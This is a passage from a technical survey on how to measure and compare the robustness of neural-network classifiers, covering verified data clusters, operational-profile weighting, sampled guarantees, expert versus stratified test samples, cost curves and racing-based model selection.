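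The last column shows whether a bound is useful in practice. For conv2, the bound protects real images with margins from 25% to 42%. For conv1, the proved limit of 44% is above the margin of even the images it classifies most confidently, so on average the bound protects none of them. All three networks are tiny by current standards, and VHAGaR had up to three hours for each pair of labels.

Two candidates' bounds are not directly comparable, even for the same perturbations, because multiplying a network's final scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. Dividing each bound by the network's highest possible margin removes that effect, but the highest margin may belong to an image of pure noise. A fairer comparison would use the same test images of a class and measure, for each candidate, the share whose margin exceeds that candidate's proved bound.

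### DeepSafe: verifying clusters of labelled data

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses labelled data to find regions where a network should give the same answer for every input, and then verifies those regions.

1. Group the labelled inputs with k-means, an algorithm that puts each input in the cluster with the nearest centre. Start with as many clusters as there are labels.
2. Split any cluster that contains more than one label, and repeat until every cluster has a single label.
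3. Shrink each cluster's radius from the distance of its furthest member to the average distance of its members, because labels are less certain near the edge.
4. Rank the clusters by density, the number of members divided by the radius, and discard the sparse ones.
5. For each wrong label, ask a verifier whether any input within the radius scores that label at least as high as the correct one.

The whole region is safe if no input in it can receive a wrong label. If only some wrong labels can be ruled out, the region is safe against those mistakes, as in one-to-one verification.

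Gopinath and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and five possible turning advisories. They grouped about 2.7 million labelled inputs into clusters, 7,100 of which had more than one member. The verifier had 12 hours to check the region defined by each of the 40 densest clusters. It proved 18 regions fully safe and nine safe against some wrong advisories, found counterexamples in six, and reached no result for three. The paper reports outcomes for only 36 of the 40 regions.

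The developers of the ACAS Xu networks advised that a counterexample was more likely to be valid if its heading and speeds matched those of nearby, correctly classified inputs. With that restriction, the verifier found no counterexamples in two of the six regions. The developers accepted the counterexamples in the other four as genuine errors, but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

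The MNIST results were much worse. The verifier checked the ten densest of 4,524 clusters. It found a counterexample for every wrong digit in eight of them, and for all but one wrong digit in the other two.

These proofs cover only a small part of the regions defined by the clusters. The ACAS Xu experiment examined under 1% of the clusters. It formed them using Euclidean distance, but the verifier could not handle that distance, so the proofs used the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. For the same radius, the L1 region lies inside the Euclidean one, so the proofs are valid, but in five dimensions it fills only about 5% of the Euclidean region's volume. The method also assumes that every input in a region has the same true label, which may be false where the data are sparse or unrepresentative.

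Clusters built from labelled data don't depend on any network, so every candidate can be scored on the same regions. When labelled data are missing, Gopinath and colleagues suggest labelling random inputs with the trained network and having the user check the labels. Two candidates with different decision boundaries would then produce different clusters, so a candidate with 18 safe regions out of 40 might have been scored on easier regions than one with 15.

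Engineers should therefore build the regions once and reuse them for every candidate. Rerunning the clustering could produce different regions, because k-means starts from random centres. The time limit for each wrong label should also be the same for every candidate. DeepSafe tests the labels in order of their scores at the centre of the cluster, and this order differs between networks, so a single limit for the whole cluster could leave different labels unchecked in each network.

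### Verified regions as safety evidence

SAFE-SCAD, a project on cars that share control with a human driver, adapted DeepSafe to a network that predicts the driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. In the project's guidance, *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu keep the centre of each cluster but let the verifier find the largest radius within which the predicted label provably stays the same. They also suggest targeted checks, such as proving that the network labels no input near a "fast" centre as slow. The same kind of check can rule out the opposite mistake, which seems more dangerous because the car might then hand over control to a driver who reacts too late.

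Grese and Pasareanu propose two uses for the resulting regions. The car's software can use them as a guard during operation by checking whether each new input falls inside one. A safety controller can also search them to help determine how far to trust a prediction. No proof covers an input outside every region, though it may still be classified correctly, so the guard's value depends on how many inputs in service fall inside a region.

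Under this method, the centres can be the same for all candidates, but the radii depend on each network. Counting regions would be misleading because one candidate's regions may be much larger than another's. It is better to use one set of realistic inputs and report the share that falls inside each candidate's verified regions. Engineers should also confirm that the proved label is the cluster's true label.

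### Cells weighted by the operational profile

A region that the system rarely encounters matters less than one it encounters often. The operational profile describes how often different kinds of input occur in service. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers who ignore this profile may spend their budget on unrealistic or extremely rare failures.

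Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, turn the idea into a score. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate two numbers for each cell $i$: the probability $\lambda_i$ that the network misclassifies a random input from it, and the probability $Op_i$ that the next input in service comes from it. The overall probability of misclassification is the weighted sum

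$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

The weights can decide which candidate is better. In this invented example, three groups of cells represent weather conditions for a sign classifier.

| Condition | Failure rate, A | Failure rate, B | Weight, rainy region | Weight, dry region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 0.3% | 90% | 95% |
| Rain | 1% | 0.5% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Fog | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
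| Weighted sum, A | | | 0.38% | 0.24% |
| Weighted sum, B | | | 0.34% | 0.32% |

Candidate B is better in the rainy region and A in the dry one, although neither network has changed.

Zhao and colleagues first measure the smallest distance in the data between inputs with different true labels, and make the cells small enough that each should have only one true label. A cell that contains labelled data takes its label from that data. If the labels conflict, the cell counts as always failing. For an empty cell, they draw random inputs and use the label that the network itself gives most often. They then estimate each cell's failure rate by sampling, and its weight by kernel density estimation, which spreads a little probability around each data point and adds up the results.

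In an example with two input numbers and 62,500 cells, the weighted failure rate was 0.49%, compared with 0.30% when all cells counted equally. Most errors were near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common. The network's ordinary test error was 1.8%. Zhao and colleagues assume that the data follow the operational profile, so the test error estimates the same quantity as the weighted failure rate. They take the low cell failure rates as a sign of robustness, but one likely reason for the gap is the voting rule, which counts no failures in an empty cell if the network gives the same wrong answer throughout it.

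The method also gives an upper limit on the failure rate at 97.5% confidence, which the paper prints as 0.4899% for this example. That figure follows only if the printed variance of 0.000004 is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the same formula gives about 0.88%.

The main difficulty is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels into ten brightness levels gives $10^{784}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues suggest examining only the most probable cells, until they cover perhaps 99% of the profile, and counting the rest as failing. This is safe, but at 99% coverage the method can't demonstrate a failure rate below 1%.

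For images, another network compressed each picture into a few numbers, which were used to form cells, and pixel noise was sampled around images from each cell. The weighted failure rates, given without upper limits, were 3.7% for an MNIST network with a test error of 2.4% and 23.4% for a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 8.5%. The CIFAR-10 estimate covered 23,000 cells and took about 43 hours at the reported speed.

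To compare two candidates, engineers must give them the same cells, weights and true labels, and for images the same compression network. The voting rule can give them different true labels. Suppose candidate A labels everything in an empty cell "stop" and candidate B labels everything there "yield". Each gets a failure rate of zero, though at least one of them is always wrong. Where the candidates disagree on a cell, engineers must either get its label from another source or count it as a failure for both. People who know the operating conditions should set the weights.

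### A sampled guarantee for each level of confidence

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, draw inputs at random from the distribution expected in service instead of dividing up the space. For each input, they record the network's confidence in its answer and the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. They get the distance from an attack program or a verifier.

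For a chosen confidence κ and perturbation size ε, a counterexample is an input with confidence of at least κ whose recorded distance is less than ε. If a large sample contains none, counterexamples are probably rare, making up less than some small share $q$ of all inputs. If at least a share $p$ of inputs reach confidence κ, then

$$P\big(\text{distance}<\varepsilon\ \big|\ \text{confidence}\ge\kappa\big)<\frac{q}{p}.$$

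With $q=0.0001$ and $p=0.01$, fewer than 1% of inputs at that confidence or above are fragile. The whole procedure needs 989,534 samples to be right with 99% probability. A weaker version with a limit of 5% needs 31,635.

The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the images or the network, because the proof uses only the two recorded numbers. It is large because the guarantee covers every combination of κ and ε at once. For a single combination chosen in advance, about 46,000 samples would give the same 1% limit.

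Engineers can use one sample to find a guaranteed distance for each confidence value, which is the smallest distance recorded at that confidence or above. Suppose a tiny sample contained inputs with confidences of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 and distances of 0.010, 0.025, 0.020 and 0.040. The guaranteed distance would be 0.010 at a confidence of 0.80, 0.020 at both 0.90 and 0.95, and 0.040 at 0.99. In a real sample, the highest confidence values get no guarantee because too few inputs reach them. The guarantee applies to the inputs at or above a given confidence as a group, not to each input individually.

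The meaning of the guarantee depends on how the program measures distance. A verifier that underestimates the distance gives a conservative guarantee, while a guarantee based on an attack covers only that attack. Neither method checks whether the classifier's answer is correct.

The guarantee also depends on drawing the samples independently from the real distribution. Blohm and colleagues show what happens if it is slightly wrong. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampled and real distributions give to any event. The limit then becomes

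$$\frac{q+\Lambda}{p-\Lambda}.$$

With the settings above, a Λ of only 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%. At 0.005, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Few engineers could show that their test data match service conditions to within a tenth of a percentage point. A larger $p$ makes the result less sensitive to Λ, but the result then covers only confidence levels that more inputs reach.

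The experiments didn't meet the sampling condition exactly either. Blohm and colleagues made their samples by adding random noise to 10,000 or 12,000 held-out images, so nearly a million samples contained about 80 to 100 noisy versions of each image. They ran 230 trials on 40 networks, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters, and checked the results on separate test images. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 trials and violated it in 19. Blohm and colleagues attribute most of the violations to particular splits of the data. Excluding those splits leaves 5 violations in 180 trials, or 2.8%, while the method allows 1%. The guaranteed distances still clearly separated networks trained against attacks from ordinary ones.

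A comparison of two candidates must use the same input distribution, preferably the same samples, and the same distance-measuring program and settings. It need not use the same confidence threshold κ. If 60% of inputs reach a confidence of 0.99 in one candidate and 20% do in the other, the guarantees at 0.99 apply to very different groups of inputs. Comparing the most confident half of inputs for each candidate avoids this problem.

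### Drawing inputs from a generator

If there are too few real data to sample from, a program can generate new inputs. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a probabilistic program, which makes a series of random choices to build an example of a given class. This program draws characters that resemble human handwriting, in 50 classes. Because it starts from the class, the true label of every image is known, and the program can generate any number of them.

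For each generated image, Li and colleagues estimate the probability that random noise changes the network's answer. Their cumulative robustness function $R(t)$ is the share of generated images for which this probability is at most a tolerance $t$. An engineer can plot $R(t)$ over all tolerances, separately for each class.

The failure probabilities are often too small to estimate by counting failures, so Li and colleagues combine two methods. They take 200 noisy copies of every image and fit a normal curve to the gap between the highest score for a wrong label and the original label's score, much as RoMA does with confidence. On a small subset of the images, they also run multi-level splitting, the staged search for rare failures. They then use the relationship between the two estimates on that subset to correct the fitted estimates for the other images.

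With 800 images, 60 of them in the subset, $R(t)$ was 95.0% at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, 86.4% at $10^{-10}$ and 73.5% at $10^{-15}$. The 95.0% means that about one image in twenty failed more often than once in 100,000 noisy copies. Over 30 repetitions, the standard deviations were 0.4, 0.9 and 2.8 percentage points, respectively. Splitting alone could process only 70 images in a similar time, and its results varied more.

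This consistency doesn't show that the values are correct. Direct counting found no failures at the two smaller tolerances, so those values rely on splitting alone, which has underestimated failure probabilities in other experiments. The value at $10^{-5}$ is more trustworthy, because direct counting gave a similar 96.7%, though from only 25 images.

All candidates in a comparison should receive the same generated images and noise, and the generator must not come from any candidate. Li and colleagues counted a failure whenever noise changed the network's answer, even if the original answer was wrong. Since the generator supplies the true label, engineers can instead count every wrong answer, so that a candidate gets no credit for giving the same wrong answer with and without noise.

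The generator is the hardest part to supply. Handwriting consists of a few strokes in a fairly regular order, and cognitive scientists had already built a program that imitates it. A road scene contains many more objects, materials and lighting conditions. If the generator left out wet signs at dusk, no candidate's score would reflect how well it classifies them.

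## Test samples supplied by domain experts

Levy and colleagues say that gRoMA's score describes a whole class only if a domain expert can supply representative samples of that class. They add that random sampling can often serve as an approximation, and leave a comparison of sampling methods to future work.

### One type of airplane

The gRoMA experiment did not use expert-supplied samples. For most classes, Levy and colleagues scored 100 arbitrary images with varied angles, lighting and resolution. For airplanes, they used only pictures of the Airbus A320-200, in the air or on the ground, to test the tool's relevance to aerospace. They expected a high score because the same aircraft appears in the CIFAR-10 training images, and the airplane class did score highest, at 99.91%.

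The sample may partly explain that result. The network had already been trained on pictures of this aircraft, and the sample left out the propeller planes and fighter jets that also belong to the class. Suppose A320s make up a fifth of the airplanes that a system encounters, and the other types have an average point score of 99.0%. The class score would then be 0.2 × 99.91 + 0.8 × 99.0 = 99.18%, which is lower than the 99.52% of the two lowest classes. The 99.0% is invented, and the real figure could just as well be close to 99.91%.

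A sample of similar images also makes gRoMA's error bound look better, because similar images tend to have similar scores and the bound depends on the spread of the scores. The bound reported for airplanes therefore applies to A320s at most. When Levy and Katz scored all the CIFAR-10 test images on a different network, airplanes ranked third, behind trucks and automobiles. This is only weak evidence that the A320 sample raised the airplane score, because the networks differ.

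A test sample containing only A320s would be right for a system that encounters no other aircraft. It would also allow a fair comparison of two candidate classifiers, provided that the conclusion is limited to A320s.

### Four different jobs for an expert

Experts can contribute to a robustness score by choosing the test inputs, listing the operating conditions, setting the size of a realistic perturbation, or judging whether a counterexample is a real error. These jobs need different skills. A pilot can list the kinds of weather that a runway camera will face, but has no special ability to pick 100 images whose average score matches the average over a year of flights.

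The choice of test conditions can determine whether two candidates look similarly robust. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) tested two traffic-sign networks with accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%. Both were robust on at least 93.9% of images under Gaussian noise, rotation and uniform brightness changes. But under pixel perturbations limited by the L∞ norm, the less accurate network was robust on about half the images and the more accurate one on almost none.

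Berghoff and colleagues also added conditions that someone familiar with roads would think of, such as stickers on signs and uneven light. Both networks were much less robust to uneven light than to uniform brightness changes, and their robustness to stickers was very low.

Conditions also occur together. In one test, 94.7% of images were robust to shifting the sign and 93.0% to rescaling it, but only 85.5% were robust to the combination. At most 12.3% of the images failed one or both of the separate tests, while 14.5% failed the combined test, so at least 2.2% failed only when the two changes occurred together. Testing each condition separately would miss these failures.

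An expert who works from a checklist relies less on memory. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of ways in which light, the air, the object or the camera can interfere with machine vision. They judged 954 of its 1,470 entries relevant to single images. Of 50 image transformations in two standard software collections, 45 matched a hazard in the catalogue.

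Hu and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation people can tolerate. They showed about 2,000 online participants original and altered images, each for a fifth of a second, and asked whether each image contained a car. Five people judged each image. They measured visible change on a scale from 0 to 1 and set the limit at the point where people's accuracy fell significantly. For simulated frost, the limit was 0.84 on photographs from ImageNet and 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, so a limit found for one kind of image may not suit another.

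The participants were lay people, who can recognise a car but probably not a tumour, so a medical system would need limits based on specialists' judgements. A human limit also only sets a standard for what a classifier should tolerate. It doesn't show how much frost the system will encounter, some of which may be too thick for people as well.

### When a counterexample is not a real error

A small perturbation can turn an untidy 1 into a shape that a person might also read as a 7. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new answer. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 random images from each dataset. They used ε = 0.03 for both datasets and also tested ε = 0.05 for MNIST.

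Afzal and colleagues could not check thousands of counterexamples by hand, so they used the predictions of other networks as votes. They counted a label as acceptable if at least three of nine MNIST networks, or four of 13 CIFAR-10 networks, predicted it. By this rule, 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives. The paper's headline rates of 6.9% and 1.95% each cover only one network at ε = 0.03, and for those two networks the researchers also checked the votes by hand.

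| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the vote | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, confirmed by hand | 35 | 8 |
| Further false positives found by hand | 44 | 27 |
| All false positives found by hand | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports 12.86% for the MNIST network, but its own counts give 11.4%. The vote found fewer than half of the false positives among the digits and fewer than a quarter among the photographs, so it is a poor substitute for a human judge.

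Afzal and colleagues then told the verifier to ignore any label that the vote considered acceptable for the original image. On the same MNIST network, false positives fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples, or 3.2%. The researchers conclude that ordinary robustness checks can be too conservative. But this network's score rose only slightly, from 294 to 307 images proved robust out of 993, or 1.3 percentage points.

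False positives affect a choice between candidates mainly when one candidate has many more of them. According to the vote, the rates for the three CIFAR-10 networks were 2.0%, 2.6% and 4.9%. If such differences could change the decision, an expert should judge the counterexamples without knowing which candidate produced them.

### Why hand-picked inputs undermine an error bound

gRoMA's error bound, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, assumes that every test input is an independent random draw from the inputs that the system will meet. An expert who picks images is doing something else. Neyman (1934), in *Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, distinguished random sampling from purposive selection, in which someone chooses the sample deliberately.

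Some experts will pick typical cases, which tends to make the robustness score too high, while others will pick the difficult cases that worry them, which tends to make it too low. People can also bias a sample without meaning to. In a classroom exercise from the Royal Statistical Society's *Biased Sampling*, participants draw objects from a bag and tend to take too many of the large ones.

A larger sample narrows the margin of error without removing this bias, which makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

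Random samples vary too. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) ranked ImageNet networks by their accuracy under attack on 10,000 randomly selected test images. Over 100 repetitions, the rank correlation with the ranking on all 50,000 images averaged 0.907, where 1 would mean the same order. But engineers can calculate the likely size of this sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

### An example with fog

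Suppose an expert assembles a test set for a sign classifier and, knowing that fog is dangerous, makes half of the images foggy. In service, only 5% of images show fog. Two candidates get these average point scores:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Fog | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Raw average of the test set | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Average weighted by service | 99.61% | 99.14% |

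Candidate 2 has the better raw average, but candidate 1 has the better weighted average. In 10,000 service images, with one random disturbance each, candidate 1 would fail on about 39 (19 in clear air and 20 in fog). Candidate 2 would fail on about 86 (76 in clear air and 10 in fog).

The weighted average predicts how often the classifier will fail over its whole service. The fog score suits a requirement that applies in fog, or a decision about whether to switch the system off when fog appears. The raw average predicts the failure rate only where half the images are foggy.

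The raw average could also be a crude way of counting failures in fog as more harmful. Clear images are 19 times as common, so giving both conditions equal weight treats a failure in fog as 19 times as bad as one in clear air. In this example, candidate 2 becomes the better choice once a failure in fog is more than 5.7 times as bad. Engineers should state how much worse they judge a failure in fog to be, rather than leave that judgement implicit in the make-up of a test set.

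The 5% share for fog is an estimate. Candidate 1 keeps its lead in the weighted average as long as fog makes up less than 23% of service, so the experts don't need to know the share exactly. Reporting this break-even value shows how much the choice depends on their estimate.

### Random draws within groups that experts define

Stratified sampling combines expert knowledge with random selection. Experts divide the operating conditions into groups, called strata, and estimate each group's share of the operational profile. Engineers then draw images at random within each group and weight the results. If group $h$ has share $W_h$, $n_h$ sampled images, an average score of $\bar s_h$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_h$, the overall score and its standard error are

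$$\hat S=\sum_h W_h\,\bar s_h,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h}}.$$

Images taken in fog can now make up half the test set without distorting the overall score, because the number of images from each group affects only its precision. The next table assumes 1,000 images and standard deviations of 2 points in clear air and 10 points in fog.

| Division of the sample | Clear images | Fog images | Standard error, overall (points) | Standard error, fog (points) |
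|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in service | 950 | 50 | 0.094 | 1.41 |
| Neyman allocation | 792 | 208 | 0.076 | 0.69 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.088 | 0.45 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall score by making each group's sample size proportional to its share multiplied by its standard deviation, but equal sample sizes give the most precise fog score. The candidates' two-point difference in fog would be only about one standard error with 50 fog images, but more than three with 500. A team with a separate requirement for fog should therefore accept a slightly less precise overall score.

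Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a similar weighting for gRoMA. In their example of an automatic braking system, the total failure rate is the sum of the failure rates under glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, each weighted by how often the condition occurs. They acknowledge that the method's reliability depends on the quality of the sampling. The example is purely illustrative and includes no measured scores and no numerical weights for glare or scratches.

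How much labelling stratified sampling saves depends on the groups. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil et al., 2024) used it to estimate the ordinary accuracy of an image classifier. An algorithm grouped the images using the classifier's own predictions of how likely it was to be right. For the same precision, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labelled images as simple random sampling on CIFAR-10, about a fifth as many on a collection of car photographs, and just as many on a third collection.

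Grouping test images helps most when the images in each group have similar results, so an expert's categories will help little if the classifier is equally robust in all of them. However, expert categories are useful for comparing candidates because they do not depend on any one network's predictions.

Engineers can oversample difficult inputs and still get a fair estimate if they know each input's probability of selection. If an input was ten times as likely to be selected, they give it a tenth of the weight. An expert who picks images by hand can't supply these probabilities, so nobody can correct the average afterwards.

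Even when selection probabilities are known, choosing samples to find failures can make an estimate less precise. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight automated ways to select 200 images. On MNIST, simple random sampling found 14.6 misclassified images on average, and stratified sampling based on the network's confidence found 38.4. DeepEST, which looks for likely failures and was introduced in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), found 80.5. Random and stratified sampling estimated accuracy about equally well, but DeepEST's estimates were less precise.

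These results may not carry over to other tasks. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated such comparisons on 17 models that classify computer code, for example by whether it contains a security flaw. Only some of the findings from image networks held, and each selection method's performance varied considerably between tasks and models. Engineers should try a selection method on fully labelled data from their own application before relying on it.

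### A separate set of hard cases

Experts often know of specific situations that a random sample would probably miss, such as a stop sign half hidden by a wet branch at dusk. These inputs belong in a separate set, and their results are best reported case by case. An average over hand-picked cases doesn't estimate a failure rate, and an error bound on that average would have no clear meaning.

The experts should finalize this set before anyone scores the candidates. If they collect the cases from candidate 1's earlier failures, candidate 1 will look worse than it should, because different networks are often fragile on different images. For the same reason, a new case that one candidate fails during testing shouldn't count in the current comparison, though the experts can add it to the set for later versions.

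### Little evidence about the experts themselves

There is little published evidence on how often experts agree about test samples, or on whether expert samples give better robustness estimates than random ones. Levy and colleagues did not compare expert samples with random ones. Afzal and colleagues do not report how many people checked the counterexamples or how often they agreed. Hu and colleagues collected five answers per image, but from lay people. The gains that Fogliato and colleagues and Guerriero and colleagues measured came from algorithms, not experts.

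Experts are still worth involving because they can name a condition that is missing from the available data, and therefore from any random sample of those data. This justifies letting them define the groups and identify gaps, but not letting them pick the individual images.

A team could check with fairly little effort how much its ranking of candidates depends on the choice of expert. Two experts would independently define the groups and their shares, and engineers would score every candidate under both schemes. If the ranking changes, the team should resolve the experts' disagreement or report both results.

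### A score meant to depend less on the sample

The Euclidean distance $r$ between an input and the nearest misclassified one is larger on average in a sample of easy images than in a sample of hard ones, even for the same network. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, tried to correct for this by dividing each distance by a measure of how easy the image is for the network to classify.

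With two classes, this measure is the log-odds of the true label, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the network's confidence in that label. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with a flat boundary, the distance of a correctly classified input is

$$r=\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $w$ is the length of the classifier's weight vector. Suppose $w=10$. An input with a confidence of 0.90 is 0.22 from the boundary, and one with a confidence of 0.99 is 0.46 from it. Dividing by the log-odds gives 0.1 for both, so it no longer matters which of them is in the sample. Misclassified inputs count as zero, however, so the share of them in the sample still affects the score.

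The proof covers only logistic regression with two classes. For deep networks, Giraudon and colleagues took 100 test images and compared the half that the network found easiest with the half it found hardest. They measured variation as the difference between the two halves' scores divided by their sum. For LeNet5 on MNIST, it fell from 0.38 with the plain average distance to 0.08 with the new score, and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.44 to 0.12. The larger of the two halves' scores was therefore 2.2 to 2.6 times the smaller with the average distance, and 1.2 to 1.3 times with the new score. This is a large improvement, but a remaining difference of 20 or 30% could still hide the gap between two close candidates.

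The score, like a margin, depends on the scale of each network's outputs, which is a more serious problem for comparing candidates. Doubling all the weights of a logistic regression, including its constant term, halves the score without changing any answer or any input's distance from the boundary. Giraudon and colleagues require that, if two classifiers are equally accurate and one has all its inputs further from the boundary, that one should never score lower. Their score can violate this requirement because it weights the inputs by each network's own confidence.

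A sample-independent score also leaves out information that engineers need. In the fog example, the choice of candidate depended on how often the classifier receives difficult images. A score designed to be the same for easy and hard samples can't reflect that frequency.

Later related work has not solved this problem. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) examines when the gap between a network's two highest output scores ranks inputs in the same order as their distance from the decision boundary. Where this holds, the gap can identify a network's more fragile inputs with little computation, but ranking inputs within one network does not provide a scale for comparing it with another.

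Li, Chen and Ho replace the chosen test images with images from a generator. They score each network by averaging a value based on the gap between its confidence in the correct label and its confidence in the strongest wrong one. For 17 CIFAR-10 networks, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with RobustBench, a public ranking based on attacks on real test images. The correlation rose to 0.90 after they adjusted the confidence scale using attacks on generated images.

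Better generators produced rankings closer to RobustBench's, but the choice of images still mattered. Li, Chen and Ho ran the same kind of attack on generated images, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.73 with the ranking from real images.

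## Choosing between candidates

Someone must decide how much each class matters before per-class scores can be used to choose a candidate. In this invented example, three candidates could fill the same sign-reading role. The scores are exact, and a sign that a network misreads even without noise counts as a failure.

| Candidate | Stop | Yield | Parking | Mean | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
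| A | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.33% | 99.2% |
| B | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.07% | 98.6% |
| C | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.50% | 98.8% |

Candidate C has the highest mean score, and A has the best score on the weakest class. If a candidate must score at least 99.5% on stop signs, only B qualifies, but it ranks last on both other measures.

The mean makes sense if all three signs are equally common and every failure does equal harm. Comparing candidates on their weakest classes makes sense if nobody can say which class matters most, but a fairly harmless class can then decide the outcome. A floor makes sense if a safety analysis has established how often the system may fail on a class. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) describes a statistical version, the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which limits one kind of error and then chooses the classifier with the fewest errors of the other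 kind. A floor needs a second step like this in case several candidates pass, and the team must be ready to reject every candidate if none does.

A floor should apply to the lower end of a confidence interval, not to the measured score. Suppose engineers measured B's 99.6% on 1,000 stop signs, and the point scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, about the same as for VGG16's airplane images. The standard error would be 0.16 points and the one-sided 95% lower limit would be 99.34%, which is below the floor. The engineers would need about 6,800 images to show that B meets the floor, and more if they used a bound that allows for fragile images missing from the sample.

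### Cost weights and cost curves

If failures on different signs can be traded off against one another, it is natural to minimise expected harm, which is a weighted sum of the failure rates for each class. The weight of a class is the frequency of its signs in service multiplied by the harm that a failure would do. The weights are hard to estimate, but rough estimates may be enough to settle the choice.

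A cost curve shows how rough the estimate can be. Drummond and Holte designed it for classifiers with two classes. If one class carries a share $x$ of the total weight, and a classifier's failure rates on the two classes are $f_1$ and $f_2$, its normalised expected cost is

$$x f_1+(1-x)f_2.$$

Each classifier corresponds to a straight line in $x$. The classifier with the lowest line at a given $x$ is the best one there, and the choice changes only where the lowest lines cross.

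Engineers can weigh stop signs against yield and parking signs combined. In the table, yield and parking signs are assumed to have equal weight.

| Share of weight on stop signs | Cost, A | Cost, B | Cost, C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.68% | 0.88% | 0.57% | C |
| 55% | 0.71% | 0.76% | 0.73% | A |
| 70% | 0.74% | 0.64% | 0.89% | B |

C is best when stop signs' share of the total weight is below 53%, A when it is between 53% and 60%, and B when it is above 60%, which means that stop signs weigh more than three times as much as each of the other classes. A team that is sure the share exceeds 60% can choose B without a more precise estimate. Averaging the costs over all possible shares would select C, but that average includes shares the team has ruled out.

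Drummond and Holte point out that the lines stay straight only if the failure rate within each class stays the same when the mix of classes changes. A city with more stop signs may also have a larger share of them half hidden by trees, and then the measured failure rate no longer applies. With many classes, a curve for one class against the rest doesn't show any trade-offs among the others.

*Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers* (Petty, 2025) presents a "safety score" that handles any number of classes. Experts assign a weight to every combination of true and predicted label and estimate how common each class will be. In Petty's illustrative weights, each severity grade of a US military safety standard weighs about ten times as much as the grade below it. If stop-sign failures weighed ten times as much as failures on each of the other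 signs, stop signs would carry 83% of the weight and B would be the clear choice.

Petty's score divides the total weight of correct answers by the total weight of all answers. A candidate that causes more expected harm can therefore outscore one that causes less, if its correct answers have enough weight. Choosing the candidate with the lowest expected harm avoids this.

### Why the rule should come before the scores

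Each of the three candidates wins under a reasonable rule, so a team that sees the scores first can justify whichever candidate it already prefers, perhaps without noticing. For example, someone who had seen the table could set a floor of 99.5% on stop signs because only B passes, and the floor would still look like a safety requirement. A team could choose other settings in the same way. The ranking of two digit networks reversed between perturbation sizes of 0.012 and 0.04, and the ranking of two sign classifiers depended on the share of foggy images.

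The team should write down the whole selection rule before anyone scores a candidate. The rule should include the floors, the class weights, the perturbation sizes, how to treat timeouts and how to break ties. The floors and weights should come from the analysis of how each failure would affect the system.

It is still useful to vary the weights after scoring and report where the choice would change. If the team finds a real mistake in the rule, such as a missing class, it should correct the rule openly and score the candidates again on new inputs.

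### Racing

Verifying every candidate on every image can take weeks of computing time. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024), in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*, reduce this time by dropping candidates during verification. They look for the network with the largest share of test images proved robust at one perturbation size.

1. For each candidate separately, sort the images by the gap between the network's two highest output scores, smallest first. A small gap suggests that the image is close to the decision boundary and therefore fragile.
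2. Verify each remaining candidate on the next image in its own order.
3. Keep only the candidates with the most proofs so far, including any that are tied.
4. Continue until the images run out. If several candidates remain, pick one at random.

The experiments covered 31 MNIST networks and 27 CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 test images for each. Full verification took 1,381 hours of processor time for MNIST and 558 hours on graphics processors for CIFAR-10. The races took 12.8 hours for MNIST and 13.2 hours for CIFAR-10, which is 108 and 42 times less, and both found the best network.

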